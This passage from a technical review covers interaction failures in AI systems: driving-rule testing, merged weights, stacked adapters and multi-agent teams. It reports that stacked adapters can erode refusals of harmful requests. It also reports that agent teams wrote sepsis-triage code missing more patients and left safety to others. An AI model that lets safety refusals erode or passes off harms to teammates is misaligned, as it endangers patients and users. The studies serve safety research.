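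Kästner and colleagues also say, too strongly, that fixing a fault in the tax program should never make the program less correct. If one step overstates income by 1,000 dollars and another overstates deductions by 1,000, the taxable income is right until somebody fixes one of them. Kästner and colleagues do acknowledge that a fix can expose a fault that another fault had hidden. The tax engineer can then identify the remaining fault from the tax rules, whereas no rule specifies what a language model should do with the word "glasses".

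Kästner and colleagues recommend designing for interactions that nobody has foreseen, by isolating components and choosing a default way to resolve conflicts. Android, for example, keeps each app's files separate and lets the user choose which app to use when several can play a video. In a car, the default could be the lowest requested speed, as in Bocovich and Atlee's rules, which resolve conflicts separately for each variable. Many systems of learned models already work like this, since the models exchange only limited messages and a final step combines their outputs. In the captioning system, that final step is the ranker, which could learn to give lower scores to sentences that mention a person.

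The captioning system shows the limits of both remedies. Its models were isolated, but the corrected word list still reached the language model through the one permitted channel, in the permitted format. The ranker was a learned resolution, and it still chose the sentence about a person. An engineer can read a written rule such as "the lowest speed wins" and prove properties of it, but can't do this with the ranker. A learned resolution may also stop working well when someone updates one of the models it was trained with.

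Telephone features also have descriptions that engineers can compare before release. The captioning models lack such descriptions, but they have names, boundaries and outputs that people can replace, so Nushi and colleagues could test them one at a time. Kästner and colleagues present their comparison as a starting point and do not test their remedies.

### Searching for conflicts in self-driving software

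*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) tested two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. Each version had four features, which handled cruise control, traffic signs, pedestrians and other obstacles. The versions differed in the rules engineers had written to decide which feature controls the brakes, accelerator and steering when the features disagree.

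The researchers' tool, FITEST, searches for driving situations in which these rules cause a failure. It varies the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It gives every simulated drive a score between 0 and 3 for each pair of a branch in the rules and a safety requirement.

| Score | What happened in the simulation |
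|---|---|
| Above 2 | The drive never reached that branch of the rules |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It reached the branch, but the rules did not override the responsible feature unsafely |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The rules overrode the feature unsafely, but the car met the requirement |
| 0 | The rules overrode the feature unsafely, and the car violated the requirement |

An unsafe override occurs, for instance, when the pedestrian feature requests 80 per cent braking but the rules pass on only 40 per cent. FITEST keeps the drives with the lowest scores, combines and alters them, and repeats this for 12 hours.

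A drive counted as an interaction failure only if it violated a requirement in the full system but not when the responsible feature ran alone. This excludes cases where the feature itself was faulty. The table shows the average number of interaction failures over 20 searches of each system.

| What guided the search | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 5.9 | 7.2 |
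| Branches and violations, without unsafe overrides | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every search reached all the branches, so running each line of the rules at least once was a poor way to find conflicts. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers had not known about them and agreed that interactions caused them.

These results concern engineered features and hand-written rules. The features were tested as executable design models, and the study does not describe them as learned. In real cars, such features often rely on neural networks for information about pedestrians and other vehicles.

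One advantage of written rules is that people can repair them. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) studies driving systems whose rules might check whether to follow a faster car before they check the speed limit, so the car speeds. Reversing the two rules fixes this. The paper's repair tool changed the order and conditions of the rules until the system passed its tests, which took 5 hours on average for one system and 11 for the other. Other automatic methods succeeded in at most 12 of 20 attempts. The captioning system's ranker has no similar list of rules to reorder.

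Later work has tested complete driving systems. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two existing testing tools on Pylot, which has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They then checked which modules had made errors before each failure. Only 126 of the 363 failures (35 per cent) involved errors in exactly one module. The other failures were not necessarily caused by interactions between modules, since two modules may each have been faulty independently.

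The study also found that many module errors do no harm. Planning errors of 0.1 metres led to a system failure in 3 per cent of cases on average, and errors of 0.5 metres in 31 per cent. A module's own test score is therefore a poor guide to how safely the car will drive.

Self-driving cars can also interact with each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that avoids another car when the other follows a fixed script, but collides with it when both plan their own routes from the same starting positions. The paper's tool, EVITA, searches for situations in which cars make each other change their plans. On Baidu's Apollo driving system, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, compared with 30 collisions of 4 kinds for an earlier tool. It also found more kinds of collision than the earlier tool with FrenetiX, a planner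 that uses a neural network to predict where nearby cars will go. These totals include every collision, so some may be due to faults that would also have caused a crash with a scripted car.

### Merging weights and stacking adapters

Models in a driving system stay separate, but developers can merge several models into one by averaging their weights, or stack adapters by adding each adapter's weight changes to the same model. Isolation then offers no protection, because the components share the same layers.

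Two safe networks can produce an unsafe one when someone merges them. Take the small network from the previous section,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose it sounds an alarm whenever y is at least 0.5. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both networks sound the alarm when x is 1. In the merged network, each neuron multiplies x by the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. So y is always 0 and the alarm never sounds.

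The failure comes from combining the networks, since neither was faulty on its own. Such complete cancellation is unlikely if both models come from the same base model, as they usually do, because their neurons still mostly correspond.

A safety proof sometimes still holds after merging. In the example of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method, any weight from 0 to 3 was safe, so averaging two versions with weights of 1 and 3 gives a weight of 2, which is also safe. More generally, averaging is safe if both versions lie in the same proven region and that region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

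Adapters that are each safe alone may not be safe when stacked. If the original weight is 2 and two adapters each add 1, either adapter alone gives a safe weight of 3, but together they give 4, which may not be safe.

Safety behaviour can get worse in a similar way. Suppose the signal for refusing in the previous section's refusal formula is again 3, and each of two adapters, trained on harmless tasks, raises r, the signal for complying, by 2.

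| Adapters | r | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| Either one | 2 | 73% |
| Both | 4 | 27% |

Each adapter alone lowers refusals by 22 percentage points, so a developer who added the two effects would expect a refusal rate of about 51 per cent with both. Whether the combined result counts as an interaction depends on the standard the developer set. If a refusal rate of 70 per cent was acceptable, each adapter passed and only the combination failed. If the model had to keep refusing 90 per cent of harmful requests, both adapters were already unsafe, and combining them made the problem worse.

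These calculations show how combined models can fail but not how often they do, so a developer has to test the combined model itself. If a test fails, the developer can turn off separate adapters one at a time to find the cause, which is no longer possible once they are merged.

### Teams that share a task

Agents that work as a team usually keep their own instructions and memory, even when they all run on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving the business goals but worse at following ethical standards. The difference remained when the researchers left out refusals.

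*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than 1,000 dollars.

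No program could do both. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to reach the safety goal. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

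The researchers gave the whole task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Anthropic models, usually with about 30 runs for each setup. The team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two less capable models.

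In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers who each wrote one part were less likely to test the whole program on real data. Their teams were also less likely to try to fix the program when they noticed that it missed patients.

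The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Naming a safety lead without writing the document often helped too. Telling all eight programmers they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

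To test their explanation, the researchers compared how many more sepsis cases each setup caught than the ordinary team. They then repeated the comparison, adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Setup | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
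| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removed 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage, which fits the explanation. It removed almost none of the document's effect, so the document probably made agents more cautious in some other way.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, most of the reduction came from the last factor, whether an agent tried to fix the harm. Testing and noticing alone explained only about 30 per cent of the single agent's advantage. Second, a language model labelled these behaviours from transcripts after being told how many sepsis cases the program had missed. It was instructed to ignore the result and quote evidence for each label, but knowing the result may still have influenced it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

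The sepsis failures look like true interactions, because the same model made safer choices when it had the whole task, and each programmer could do its own part as instructed. No agent gained a forbidden capability, so these failures differ from the joint capabilities in Spera's theorem. The earlier check had tested an agent responsible for the result, but no agent in the team had that responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite work showing that people can misuse combinations of individually safe models for tasks that none of the models does reliably alone.

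### Agents that serve different people

The programmers had a common goal, but agents increasingly act for different people who share a limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare groups in which each user had their own agent against a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of these settings, with the separate agents able to message each other. The first two rows give the share of the best possible value achieved, and the third gives the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

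| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The coordinator may do better partly because it receives every user's request directly. But the groups also behaved differently as they grew. With the computing budget, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took any action in groups of four, compared with 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved both Claude models' results at every group size.

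A messaging channel is also a component, and adding one had opposite effects in two settings. With the computing budget, Opus 5 agents achieved 7 per cent of the possible value when they could not exchange messages and 30 per cent when they could. In the clinic, where agents also had shared patient notes, messaging lowered their success rate from 81.0 to 69.5 per cent. Checking the clinic's agents before messaging was added would therefore have overestimated how well they performed with it.

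Some of the clinic's failures came from habits of the individual agents. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead, and Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on relevant information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent achieved by a coordinator without them. This suggests that the original shortfall was not purely a coordination problem. A fairer test would give the coordinator the same instructions.

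Other failures can occur even when no agent has a bad habit. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes agents that choose between two services, A and B.

In one experiment in the 2026 paper, nine agents with unfinished jobs all received the same accurate record showing that service A worked. Each agent could sensibly choose A, but if all nine did, service B went unused. To complete eight jobs, some agents had to choose B, and the record did not show which ones should. If the agents had known both services' capacities, they could each have chosen A with 81 per cent probability, which would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

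In the remaining setting of Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking. One user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But it had the message in view in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, because it often checked out before reading its messages. This timing problem resembles the race between automatic callback and automatic recall, two telephone features that act at the same moment.

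The researchers reran episodes in which the group had failed to honour the request, with different remedies.

| Remedy | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Without the plain rerun as a control, a lead agent would seem to have rescued nearly half of the failed Opus 5 episodes. Blocking early checkouts worked much better, and it didn't require retraining a model or predicting what users would ask for. But like Marples and Magill's feature manager, it needs a single point through which every order passes, which agents that book through several companies may not have.
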